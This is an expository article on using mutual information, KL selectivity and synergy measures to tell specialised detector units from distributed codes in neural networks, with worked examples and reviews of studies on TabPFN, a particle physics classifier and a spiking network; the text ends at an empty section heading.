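# Specialised and Distributed Representations in Neural Networks, Measured by Mutual Information

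## Specialised units, distributed codes and mutual information

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units, with weighted connections between them. A network trained to recognise cats holds information about whether a picture shows a cat. This information may be in one unit that responds to cats and little else, which researchers call a specialised unit or a detector. It may instead be spread across many units, each of which also helps represent other things, as a distributed representation. To study where the information is, researchers can use mutual information, a quantity that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication. It measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about a property of the picture by reading one unit or several together.

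### A small image classifier

An example is a network that sorts greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into four classes: cat, horse, bicycle and truck. The network receives 1,024 pixel values, passes them through a layer of eight hidden units and gives its answer through four output units, one per class. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel value by a connection weight, adds up the products and applies a function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. This value is the unit's activation for that picture. Training adjusts the weights until the correct output unit has the highest activation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and has only the coding supplied by the outside world.

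A task variable is a labelled property of the input. Here the class is one, with four values. Kind (animal or vehicle) is another, and so is size, if cats and bicycles count as small and horses and trucks as large. Suppose that the test set holds 400 pictures, 100 of each class, and that a unit counts as "on" when its activation exceeds 0.5. In an ideal case, four of the hidden units might respond like this:

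| Hidden unit | Cat | Horse | Bicycle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat unit | on | off | off | off |
| Animal unit | on | on | off | off |
| Small unit | on | off | on | off |
| Mixed unit | on | off | off | on |

### Grandmother cells and their critics

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished between local and distributed representations, a distinction that carried over into the later dispute. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

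Their case for distribution rested largely on efficiency. Take the position of a dot on a plane, and let accuracy mean the number of positions that a code can tell apart along a line. With one unit for each small zone of the plane, accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. With large, overlapping circular zones, every dot switches on many units at once, and accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units n multiplied by the radius r of the zones. In a space of k dimensions the rule becomes

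accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

so that doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies accuracy by 32. Each unit on its own becomes vaguer while the combination of active units becomes more exact. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding, and noted that it breaks down when many dots crowd into the same zones.

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually call the local alternative a "grandmother cell". In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart reserves that name for a unit that responds to one particular object, and calls a unit that responds to every member of a category a gnostic unit. Both count as local. By these definitions, the cat unit in the table is a gnostic unit.

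Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, defended localist models and defined them by the presence of local representations, not by the absence of distributed ones. Under this definition, a localist model has, for each familiar entity of a given type, at least one unit that responds maximally to it. The model may have several copies of that unit, and the unit may respond more weakly to other, similar things. Page (2017) restated the definition in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, quotes his own 2009 article to make clear that grandmother cell theory covers only familiar items, and that nobody ever proposed that people have neurons for faces they have never seen.

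The localist view predicts that a network that can recognise cats has at least one unit whose activation peaks for cats, and that this peak signals a cat. On the distributed view, a typical unit responds to several classes, so one unit's activation is not enough to identify the class, but the pattern across many units is.

The two predictions look much alike in recordings. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland give the example of a localist model of word reading in which the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue". Most localist theories also assume redundant copies of units. Under either theory, then, each entity activates several units, and each unit responds to several entities. Bowers argued in 2009 that the distinction depends on whether a neuron codes for more than one thing, whatever it responds to. Plaut and McClelland object that he never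 defined "codes for".

They add that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of entities, which matters for every measurement of this kind. Letter units, for example, are local for letters but distributed for words. Similarly, the animal unit is local for kind but only part of the code for class. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, go further and argue that neither the tuning of single units nor the number of active units distinguishes the two codes. If a local unit is one with a meaningful label, inventing a word for "cat or truck" would make the mixed unit local. A network with one unit per letter has one active unit when it receives one letter and two when it receives two, although the network has not changed.

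In their reply to Page's manifesto, *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, Plaut and McClelland (2000) argued that learning should discover what units represent, rather than modellers fixing it in advance. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, tested whether local units emerge through learning by training small networks to sort 500-bit patterns into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as local when its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the other nine. Usually between 0 and 10% of hidden units met this criterion. Dropout, a training method that disables random units, raised the average from about 18 local units per network to about 74 when it disabled 90% of the layer. With only ten classes, many of these units must have been local to the same class. Networks with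 one output unit per class, like the classifier above, learned very few local units in the hidden layer. The data were artificial, with a block of identical bits in every member of a class, and local units disappeared once the experimenters corrupted enough of that block. Even so, the result shows that networks trained in this way can learn local units.

### Entropy, mutual information and a worked example

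Information theory starts from uncertainty. If a task variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The four equally frequent classes have an entropy of 2 bits, and kind has an entropy of 1 bit. A unit's state also has an entropy. Hinton and colleagues used this to argue against local codes, since an on/off unit conveys 1 bit if it is on half the time and much less if it is rarely on. The cat unit, which is on for a quarter of the pictures, has an entropy of 0.81 bits. A perfect detector for one of a thousand equally frequent classes would have an entropy of about 0.011 bits.

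Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once the activity X of a unit is known:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, and an equivalent formula compares the joint probabilities with those that independent variables would have:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information I(X;Y) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. For an on/off unit, it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. When X is the activity of one unit, I(X;Y) is the per-unit information.

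Now take a fifth hidden unit, a noisy version of the animal unit, and count its responses to the 400 test pictures:

| | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Vehicle | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Before anyone reads the unit, the uncertainty about kind is 1 bit. Of the 240 pictures that switch the unit on, three quarters show animals, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. Of the 160 that leave it off, one eighth show animals, so the entropy is 0.544 bits. The unit is on for 60% of pictures, so the conditional entropy is 0.6 × 0.811 + 0.4 × 0.544 = 0.704 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.704 = 0.296 bits. Summing the four cells in the second formula gives the same result: 0.263 − 0.150 − 0.100 + 0.283 = 0.296. An observer who guesses "animal" whenever the unit is on and "vehicle" whenever it is off will be right for 320 of the 400 pictures,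 or 80%. The unit still supplies less than a third of the 1 bit needed, because mutual information drops quickly as the error rate rises from zero.

The choice of task variable matters just as much. The ideal animal unit carries 1 bit about class, since it reduces the candidates from four to two, while the ideal cat unit carries 0.81 bits. A ranking by information about class would therefore place the animal, small and mixed units above the cat unit, the only one in the table dedicated to a single class.

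For groups of units one more definition is necessary. Conditional mutual information is what a unit X₂ adds about Y for an observer who already knows X₁:

I(X₂;Y|X₁) = H(Y|X₁) − H(Y|X₁,X₂)

Joint information, the information that the two units carry when read together, is then the first unit's information plus what the second adds:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

Knowledge of X₁ can lower the contribution of X₂ below what X₂ carries alone, and it can also raise it.

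### Processing cannot add information

By the data processing inequality, a signal that depends on a source only through an earlier signal cannot carry more information about the source than the earlier signal does. The classifier's hidden layer works only from the picture, so it can hold at most as much information about the class as the picture does. Training cannot create information about the class in the hidden layer. It can only change how much of the picture's information the layer keeps and how that information is distributed across the units. Converting an activation into "on" or "off" is also a processing step, so the 0.296 bits are a lower limit on what the noisy unit's full, graded activation carries.

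The presence of information in a representation is therefore weak evidence that the information can be used. Plaut and McClelland observe that the retina contains all the relevant information about an object in view but cannot support recognition alone, because later visual areas have to re-represent that information before the brain can use it. The retina would still get the maximum score on a measure of mutual information.

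### Copies, shares and combinations

"Distributed" covers at least three arrangements, and the classifier can show each of them.

Several units may carry the same information. If a second unit always matches the ideal animal unit, each carries 1 bit about kind, and together they still carry only 1 bit. Information theorists call this overlap redundancy. Whether a redundant code counts as distributed depends on the definition. Spratling and Johnson note that two active units with identical weights look like a distributed code if one counts active units, but one could equally call this a local code with a duplicate unit, as Page's definition does.

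Units may also carry separate parts of the information. The animal unit and the small unit each carry 1 bit about class, and together they carry 2 bits, which identifies the class completely. Hinton and colleagues describe such a code for the dot on the plane, in which one group of units gives the horizontal position and another gives the vertical position. This code uses few units, but it fails when two dots appear at once, because the activity does not show which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one.

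Finally, the information may exist only in the combination. The small unit and the mixed unit are each on for one of the two animals and one of the two vehicles, so each alone carries 0 bits about kind. Together they carry 1 bit, because their states agree for cats and horses and differ for bicycles and trucks. This is pure synergy. The 1986 chapter describes a case with the same structure, in which a response unit should fire for two of the four pairings of two horizontal and two vertical positions and stay silent for the other two. No weights from the separate position units can achieve this, because a weighted sum high enough for both wanted pairings will also be high enough for at least one unwanted one. An output unit that summed the small and mixed units would fail to identify kind for the same reason, even though the two units together carry the full bit.

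The arrangement these same two units form depends on the task variable. The small unit and the mixed unit each carry 1 bit about class and together carry 2 bits, so they are separate shares. They form a pure combination only with respect to kind. Trained networks need not fit any one of these arrangements. In coarse coding, for example, neighbouring units with overlapping zones hold partly the same and partly different information.

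Neuroscientists were drawing conclusions about codes from joint information well before anyone had distinguished these cases. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys and found that information about which face the animal saw grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons they read, by roughly 0.35 to 0.5 bits per neuron. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed". To test this inference, Page deliberately built a local network of 110 units, each tuned to a different one of 110 face patterns, which classified every pattern correctly. He then measured groups of up to 14 units, always leaving out the unit tuned to the face in question. Information again grew almost linearly at first, by about 0.23 to 0.4 bits per unit. A unit tuned to a great-aunt, for example, responds fairly strongly to a grandmother who resembles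 her and hardly at all to a wrestler, so it helps distinguish the two without representing either. Page's simulation does not challenge the finding that activity in the monkeys' neurons was distributed in Plaut and McClelland's sense, but it undercuts the further inference that there were no local units.

Researchers use mutual information to infer how artificial networks represent task variables. When a single unit carries high information about a variable, they conclude that the unit is a specialised detector for it. When a group's joint information about a variable exceeds the sum of its members' individual information, they conclude that the group represents the variable in a distributed way.

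## Finding detector units one at a time

To find specialised units, researchers measure the information in each unit of a network separately and then examine the units with the highest scores. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on labelled inputs, preferably ones that played no part in training, and record the activation of every unit for every input.
2. Sort each unit's activations into a small number of bins.
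3. For every pairing of a unit with a task variable, count how often each bin occurs with each label, treat the frequencies as probabilities and compute the mutual information. The results fill a table with a row for each unit and a column for each task variable.
4. Rank the units within each column.
5. Compare the top values with those that chance alone would produce.
6. Inspect the top units to find out what they respond to.

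Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, followed the first four steps with small networks that classified handwritten digits, items of clothing or colour photographs. They split each unit's output into two bins, at 0.5 for sigmoid units, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 for rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative. Finer bins hardly changed the ranking of units within a layer.

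Amjad and colleagues warn against ranking units from different layers together. In the digit and clothing networks, individual units in the second hidden layer generally carried more information about the class than units in the first, so a ranking of the whole network would mostly sort the units by depth. By the data processing inequality, the second layer as a whole cannot hold more information about the class than the first, so they suggest that its units repeat much of the same information.

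The fifth step matters because the table can be very large. A network with 2,304 units and 24 task variables has 55,296 pairings, and about 2,765 of them would pass a test at the 5% level even if no unit were related to any variable. Mutual information estimates from small samples also tend to be above zero even when the variables are independent. A permutation test deals with both problems. The researcher shuffles the labels among the inputs, recomputes the whole table and records its largest entry. After many repetitions, a pairing counts as significant only if its original value exceeds the largest entry in at least 95% of the shuffled tables.

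### Which units each score favours

With ten equally frequent classes, the class has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A perfect detector is on for every picture of one class and off for every other picture. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, all of which is information about the class, because the class fully determines its state. A splitter, which is on for five classes and off for the other five, carries 1 bit. Ranking units by mutual information therefore puts the splitter above the detector, as it put the animal unit above the cat unit in the four-class example.

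This happens because mutual information is an average over all pictures. The detector identifies the class for one picture in ten. For the other nine it only rules out one class, which lowers the uncertainty from 3.32 to 3.17 bits. The splitter halves the number of candidate classes for every picture.

Amjad and colleagues proposed a score that depends only on the class that a unit distinguishes best. Its basis is specific information, which compares the distribution of a unit's activity X for class y with the distribution over all classes:

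i(y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [ p(x|y) / p(x) ]

This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Mutual information is the average of i(y) over the classes, weighted by their frequency. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the largest i(y).

The detector's specific information is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for its own class and log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for each of the other nine. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits, as before, but the maximum is 3.32 bits. For the splitter, every class gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, so the average and the maximum are both 1 bit. Kullback-Leibler selectivity therefore ranks the detector above the splitter, the reverse of their order by mutual information.

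A maximum can never be smaller than an average, so Kullback-Leibler selectivity is always at least as large as mutual information. The two can be equal without being zero, since the splitter scores 1 bit on both. This contradicts Amjad and colleagues, who state that the two are equal only when both are zero.

Two other scores are common. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, used normalised mutual information, which adjusts for the entropies of the two variables:

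I(X;Y) / √( H(X) H(Y) )

It runs from 0 for independent variables to 1 for variables that determine each other. Alternatively, one can replace the ten-valued class with ten yes/no variables, such as "cat or not", and take the highest of the ten mutual informations. Amjad and colleagues call this labelled mutual information. The table compares all four scores for units that are on for one, two or five of the ten classes:

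| Unit is on for | Mutual information (bits) | Normalised mutual information | Kullback-Leibler selectivity (bits) | Labelled mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 0.47 | 0.38 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Two classes | 0.72 | 0.47 | 2.32 | 0.27 |
| Five classes | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Normalisation narrows but does not close the gap between the detector and the splitter. The detector ranks first on both of the scores that single out one class.

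Kullback-Leibler selectivity also has weaknesses. A unit can score highly despite many false alarms. One that is on for 80% of the pictures of one class and 5% of all other pictures scores 1.72 bits, well above the perfect splitter, even though more than a third of the pictures that switch it on belong to other classes. Its mutual information with the class is only 0.21 bits. The score also does not depend on which class a unit distinguishes. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is particularly easy to recognise, every highly ranked unit may be a detector for that class, and a researcher who kept only those units could not tell the other classes apart. The number of bins can matter too. In one clothing network with sigmoid units, Kullback-Leibler selectivity rose between the first and second hidden layers, but the rise was visible only with more than two bins.

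None of the scores in the table depends on the direction of a response, so a unit that is off for cats and on for everything else scores the same as a unit that is on only for cats. Average precision, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses to find units in language models, does depend on direction. It ranks sentences by a unit's activation, and the unit scores highly if the sentences that belong to a concept come first.

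### Diagnostic codes in TabPFN

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applied the procedure to TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables. Given a set of labelled rows, TabPFN predicts the label of a new row without further training. Each of its 12 layers represents the data as vectors of 192 numbers. Knauer and Rodner treated each entry of these vectors as a unit, which gave 2,304 units.

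The data came from visits to a hospital emergency department, with 64 features per visit, such as heart rate, main complaint and earlier admissions. TabPFN predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these two, and hospitalisation. It performed well, with an area under the curve between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concepts were codes from the International Classification of Diseases, covering 24 broad categories, 1,239 narrower ones and 5,684 specific diagnoses. For each concept, the task variable was whether a visit had received that code.

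Knauer and Rodner did not rank the units by mutual information directly. They turned each unit's rank for a concept into a surprisal:

surprisal = −ln(share of units with at least as much information about the concept)

The selectivity of a unit for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. A unit with equal surprisals for 24 concepts would have a selectivity of about 0.04 for each, while a unit with a high surprisal for only one concept would have a selectivity close to 1 for that concept.

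Surprisal depends only on rank, so the top-ranked unit for each concept receives the maximum, ln 2,304 = 7.74, even if it carries almost none of the information about that concept. Selectivity depends on the list of concepts. It tends to be higher when the list is short, and it does not fall when a unit also responds strongly to something that is not on the list.

For each task, Knauer and Rodner looked for the pairs of units and concepts that no other pair beat on both scores, and from these they chose the pair with the best combined score. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals by the formula above:

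| Prediction task | Unit | Concept | Surprisal | Rank among 2,304 units | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 113, layer 12 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | 49, layer 8 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 62, layer 1 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

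The result was significant for two of the four tasks. Most units were neither salient nor selective for any code, and the highest selectivity was 0.73. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that they found no grandmother cell, meaning a unit that responds almost exclusively to one concept, but claim the first evidence that some units in a model of this kind are moderately selective for broad concepts.

The ranks weaken even this claim, because four other units carried at least as much information about congenital malformations as the winning unit did, and six carried at least as much about transport accidents as unit 49. Since the scores are ranks, they also don't show how many bits any of these units carried.

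Knauer and Rodner compared their search with sparse probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from the activations of a few units. One method trained a classifier on all units and chose the unit with the most influence on its predictions. The other trained a separate classifier on each unit and chose the best. Neither found a pair of unit and concept that beat the search's results, and neither could have, because the search had already evaluated every pair available to the probes using the same two scores.

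### The independence assumptions

The p-values in the table rest on the assumptions that the mutual informations of different units with a concept are independent, and that a unit's surprisals for different concepts are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that a unit reaches a selectivity of s or more by chance is (1 − s)^(C−1), where C is the number of concepts. Knauer and Rodner multiplied the smaller of the p-values for surprisal and selectivity by 2NC, where N is the number of units, to allow for the number of tests.

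After this correction, surprisal alone can never be significant, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/N, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner note that significance therefore depends entirely on selectivity.

The assumption about units is probably false, but this does little harm. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six models for tabular data, including the second version of TabPFN, and found that adjacent layers generally hold very similar representations, so many of the 2,304 units may be near copies of units in neighbouring layers. Multiplying by the number of tests is still valid when the tests depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary.

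Dependence between concepts is a more serious problem, because the formula for selectivity assumes that concepts are independent. Unit 113 had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations and a selectivity of 0.73, so its surprisals for all other concepts add up to only about 2.3. By chance, each would average about 1. If the sum included all 23 other broad categories, their average was 0.1, which means that roughly nine in ten units carried at least as much information about a typical category as unit 113 did. Unit 113 stands out mainly because it carries so little information about everything else.

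The formula treats those 23 low scores as independent, but they could have a single cause. For instance, the unit's activation might hardly vary and so carry little information about any common diagnosis. Suppose that a tenth of all units are uninformative in this way, and that the ranking for some rare diagnosis is pure chance because few visits received that code. The probability that at least one of the top five units for the rare diagnosis is uninformative is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Such a unit would appear highly selective without being a detector for anything. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but the p-value of 0.0000021 does not rule it out. Knauer and Rodner list scarce data and the hierarchy of codes among the factors their test does not account for.

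In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) later changed both the scores and the test. They used normalised mutual information in place of surprisal, and defined selectivity as one concept's share of the unit's total. For the test, they shuffled the visits for all codes at once, which kept co-occurring diagnoses together, and compared the original values with the largest values from the shuffled data. They also removed codes with fewer than 100 cases. In a newer, 24-layer TabPFN, less than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective for a concept.

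The top pairs now involved cancer, obesity, fluid and electrolyte disorders, circulatory disease, heart failure, mental disorders and depression. Transport accidents and congenital malformations were no longer among them, although all 24 broad categories were still in the analysis. The model, the patient sample and the method had all changed, so the comparison does not prove that the earlier detectors were due to chance. The better test does support the general finding that a small number of units carry selective information.

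### Inspecting the winners

A high score shows that a unit's activity is related to a variable, but the unit may be responding to something else that often accompanies that variable. In the first TabPFN study, Knauer and Rodner found that, for visits involving a transport accident, the three input features with the most mutual information with unit 49 were recent hospitalisations, oxygen saturation and an index of case urgency. They suggested that the unit might encode signs of a chest injury from an accident, but the same features would fit many other emergencies.

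Roxlo and Reece's earlier study of particle physics checked more thoroughly what its network's units did. The network had 19 inputs and 11 hidden layers, and they trained it on about 10 million events to distinguish simulated decays of stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from ordinary collisions. Physicists had already designed a variable for this problem, m_T2, which combines the momenta of two leptons (here electrons or muons) with the missing momentum that undetected particles carry away. In most ordinary collisions m_T2 cannot exceed the mass of the W boson, so a higher value suggests a new particle.

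Roxlo and Reece measured the normalised mutual information between m_T2 and one influential unit in each of three hidden layers. It was 0.31 in the second and third layers and 0.20 in the fifth. The same units' normalised mutual information with the network's final output rose from 0.20 to 0.22 and then 0.36. The network appeared to form something like m_T2 in its earlier layers and then move to a different, perhaps better criterion. On a measure of how clearly an experiment would detect the new particle, the network scored 1.72, compared with 1.56 for the best threshold on m_T2 alone.

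They then examined the unit in the second layer by replacing one input at a time with a random value from the data and recording how much the unit's activation changed. The missing momentum and the momenta and angles of the two leptons affected the activation most. They also started from random inputs and adjusted them step by step to increase the activation. The resulting artificial events had high missing momentum and energetic leptons that pointed away from it.

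A weighted sum of five inputs reproduced the unit's behaviour fairly well, whereas computing m_T2 requires a search over every way of dividing the missing momentum between two invisible particles. The unit therefore tracked m_T2 without performing that search, which could not have been inferred from the mutual information of 0.31. Artificial inputs have their own drawback, because the adjustment can produce physically impossible events, as Roxlo and Reece point out.

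For image classifiers, researchers can test an interpretation of a unit on new pictures. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes an automated way to do this. The method groups the images that activate a unit most strongly and uses a vision-language model to propose a concept for each group. It then uses an image generator to produce new pictures of the concept and measures how often the unit responds to them. This guards against a label that fits only the images it was based on.

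Testing a unit on new images of its concept is not enough, however, because a unit that responds to nearly every image will also pass. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, counting a label as confirmed if the unit responded to at least 80% of images of its concept. One unit, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of the images of its concept but also to 52.57% of the others. If half of all images showed snowy mountains, this unit would provide only about 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to identify them. Of the 32 units, 29 also responded significantly more strongly to their concept than to other images, but the two sets of responses can still overlap heavily when the difference is significant.

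### Information and connectivity in a spiking network

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examines whether the most informative units occupy a special place in the network. The study used a spiking network, whose units emit discrete pulses, or spikes, over time. The network sorted photographs into 100 classes with 72% accuracy. It processed each of 10,000 test images in four time steps, and the researchers computed the mutual information between a unit's spikes and the image's class. The main text describes the spike variable as the number of spikes per image, from zero to four, but the appendix describes it as spike or no spike.

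The researchers defined a functional connection as a significant positive correlation between the spikes of two units in consecutive layers. In the last layer, units with more functional connections tended to carry more information about the class, and a cluster of units had both many connections and high information. The relation was weaker in the earlier layers. The responses of highly informative units also changed less when the researchers slightly altered the images to mislead the network.

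These correlations do not show that the connections make units informative. The researchers calculated the correlations from responses to the same labelled images, and two units that both respond to roads will fire together whenever a road appears, even if neither influences the other. An informative unit will tend to have many functional connections simply because other units also respond to the class. In the last pair of layers, functional connections were about as common between units that were not directly connected as between units that were. The researchers did not ablate units or intervene on them in any other way, but they list this as future work.

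The large number of classes also affects which units count as informative. A perfect on/off detector for one of 100 equally frequent classes carries only 0.08 bits about the class, while a unit that splits the classes in half carries 1 bit. The researchers also computed information for each class separately and used it to find each unit's preferred class. But the highly connected, informative units in the last layer may include many that separate large groups of classes and few that detect a single class.

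## Comparing joint information with the sum over units

A ranking of single units misses information that exists only in combinations. In the four-class example, a search for detectors of kind (animal or vehicle) would pass over the small and mixed units, which identify it only together. To catch such cases, researchers measure a group of units jointly. They treat each combination of the units' states as one value of a single variable, compute its mutual information with the task variable, and subtract the per-unit informations. For n units X₁, …, Xₙ and a task variable Y, the whole-minus-sum difference is

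D = I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Y)

A positive D is a surplus and a negative D is a deficit. Some papers, such as *Redundancy in simultaneously recorded units*, subtract in the opposite order, so positive numbers mean redundancy.

### Dependence within and across classes

Whether a group has a surplus depends on how its units vary together. Total correlation measures the dependence among any number of variables:

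TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero when the units are independent. For two units, it equals their mutual information. Five units that always match, each with an entropy of 1 bit, have a total correlation of 5 − 1 = 4 bits. To get the conditional version, TC(X₁,…,Xₙ|Y), we compute total correlation separately for the pictures of each class and average the results, weighting each class by its frequency.

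Every mutual information is an entropy minus a conditional entropy, so

D = [H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ|Y)] − Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ|Y)]

Collecting the terms that contain Y, and then those that do not, gives

D = [Σ H(Xᵢ|Y) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ|Y)] − [Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)]

D = TC(X₁,…,Xₙ|Y) − TC(X₁,…,Xₙ)

The joint information therefore exceeds the sum over units only if the units depend on one another more within classes than across the whole data set. This cannot happen when the units vary independently within every class, because the first term is then zero. The joint information cannot fall below the sum if the units are independent across the whole data set.

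Two noisy animal units that make their errors independently are each on for 90% of animals and 30% of vehicles, as in the earlier example, and each carries 0.296 bits about kind. The sum over the two units is 0.592 bits, but their joint information is only 0.489 bits, a deficit of about 0.10 bits. Because both units tend to be on for animals, the state of one helps predict the state of the other across all pictures, though not within animals or within vehicles. The sum counts this shared tendency twice.

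### Synergy minus redundancy

For two units, the result reduces to

D = I(X₁;X₂|Y) − I(X₁;X₂)

Information theorists call this quantity interaction information or co-information, and they disagree about its sign convention. It is symmetric, so swapping the task variable with one of the units does not change its value. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* applies it to a single neuron and the animal's position and direction of movement. When the analysis used firing rates, the neurons represented position and direction synergistically. However, each position occurred equally often with both directions in that task, so the two were independent, and the joint information could not have been less than the sum.

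With three or more units, interaction information and the whole-minus-sum difference are no longer the same. For example, if we group the small and mixed units with a third unit that switches on at random, the group still has a surplus of 1 bit about kind. But the interaction information of the three units and kind is zero, because no part of the information requires all three units.

Partial information decomposition (PID), a family of methods covered later, separates what the difference lumps together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out the two-unit case. Joint information has four parts: redundancy (Red), the unique information of each unit (Un₁ and Un₂) and synergy (Syn). Each unit on its own supplies the redundant part and its own unique part:

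I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Subtracting the last two lines from the first leaves

D = Syn − Red

There are three equations for four unknowns, so the mutual informations alone fix the difference between synergy and redundancy but neither quantity by itself.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Information that each of k units carries on its own is counted once in the joint information and k times in the sum, so it lowers D by k − 1 times its size. Information that requires several units is counted in the joint information but not in the sum. If D is positive, some information must be unavailable from any single unit, and the group has at least D bits of synergy.

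### Four codes

Four small codes show how the two terms combine. The units are free of noise, and all values are in bits.

| Code | Task variable | Sum over units | Joint information | Difference D | Total correlation within classes | Total correlation overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Exclusive-or | Kind | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) Two identical units | Kind | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (c) Four binary digits | 16 classes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
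| (d) One shared bit, one combined bit | Four classes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Code (a) is the pair of small and mixed units. The exclusive-or (xor) of two inputs is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so here it is 0 for animals and 1 for vehicles. Across all pictures, one unit's state doesn't help predict the other's, but within either category it predicts the other's perfectly.

Code (b) consists of the ideal animal unit and its redundant copy. With ten identical units, the difference would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

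Code (c) represents 16 equally frequent classes, numbered 0 to 15, in binary, with one unit per digit. Every unit is on for eight classes, and every class is a pattern over four units, so the code is distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense. Each unit provides 1 bit about the class that no other unit provides, so the sum over units equals the joint information of 4 bits and there is no surplus.

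Code (d) needs an extra property of the pictures. Suppose the objects face left or right, equally often in every class. Let A be kind, B direction and C size, so that A and C together give the class. Unit 1 has four activation levels, one for each combination of A and B. Unit 2 also has four, one for each combination of A and (B xor C). Each unit alone gives A, which is 1 bit about the class, but no information about C, because B is unrelated to size and B xor C gives no information about size unless B is known. Together the units give both A and C, or 2 bits. The sum over units is also 2 bits, because it counts A twice and omits C, so one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy.

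Codes (c) and (d) both have a difference of zero, although the units in (c) are entirely independent and those in (d) depend on each other both within and across classes. A difference of zero therefore does not show that a group has no synergy. It also does not show that a code is local. A local code for the same 16 classes, with one perfect detector per class, has a difference of −1.40 bits, because each detector carries 0.337 bits but all 16 together carry only 4 bits. Two of those detectors have a difference of −0.006 bits, which no experiment would distinguish from the zero of code (c).

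A true surplus proves synergy, but the group may still contain a detector. (In small samples, a surplus can also be false, as the next section explains.) For example, two units could be added to the ideal cat unit, which carries 0.81 bits about class. The first is on for every left-facing picture. The second is on for left-facing pictures of anything but a horse, and for right-facing horses. Neither added unit carries any information about class by itself, but together they identify horses. The three units jointly carry 1.5 bits, a surplus of 0.69 bits, even though one of them is a perfect detector for cats.

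The surplus also depends on which units are measured. Adding the ideal animal unit to the small and mixed units leaves the joint information about kind at 1 bit but raises the sum from 0 to 1 bit, so the surplus disappears. An experimenter who measured only the original pair would conclude that the network represents kind in a distributed way, even though the same layer contains a dedicated unit for kind.

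### Pairs of spikes and pairs of neurons

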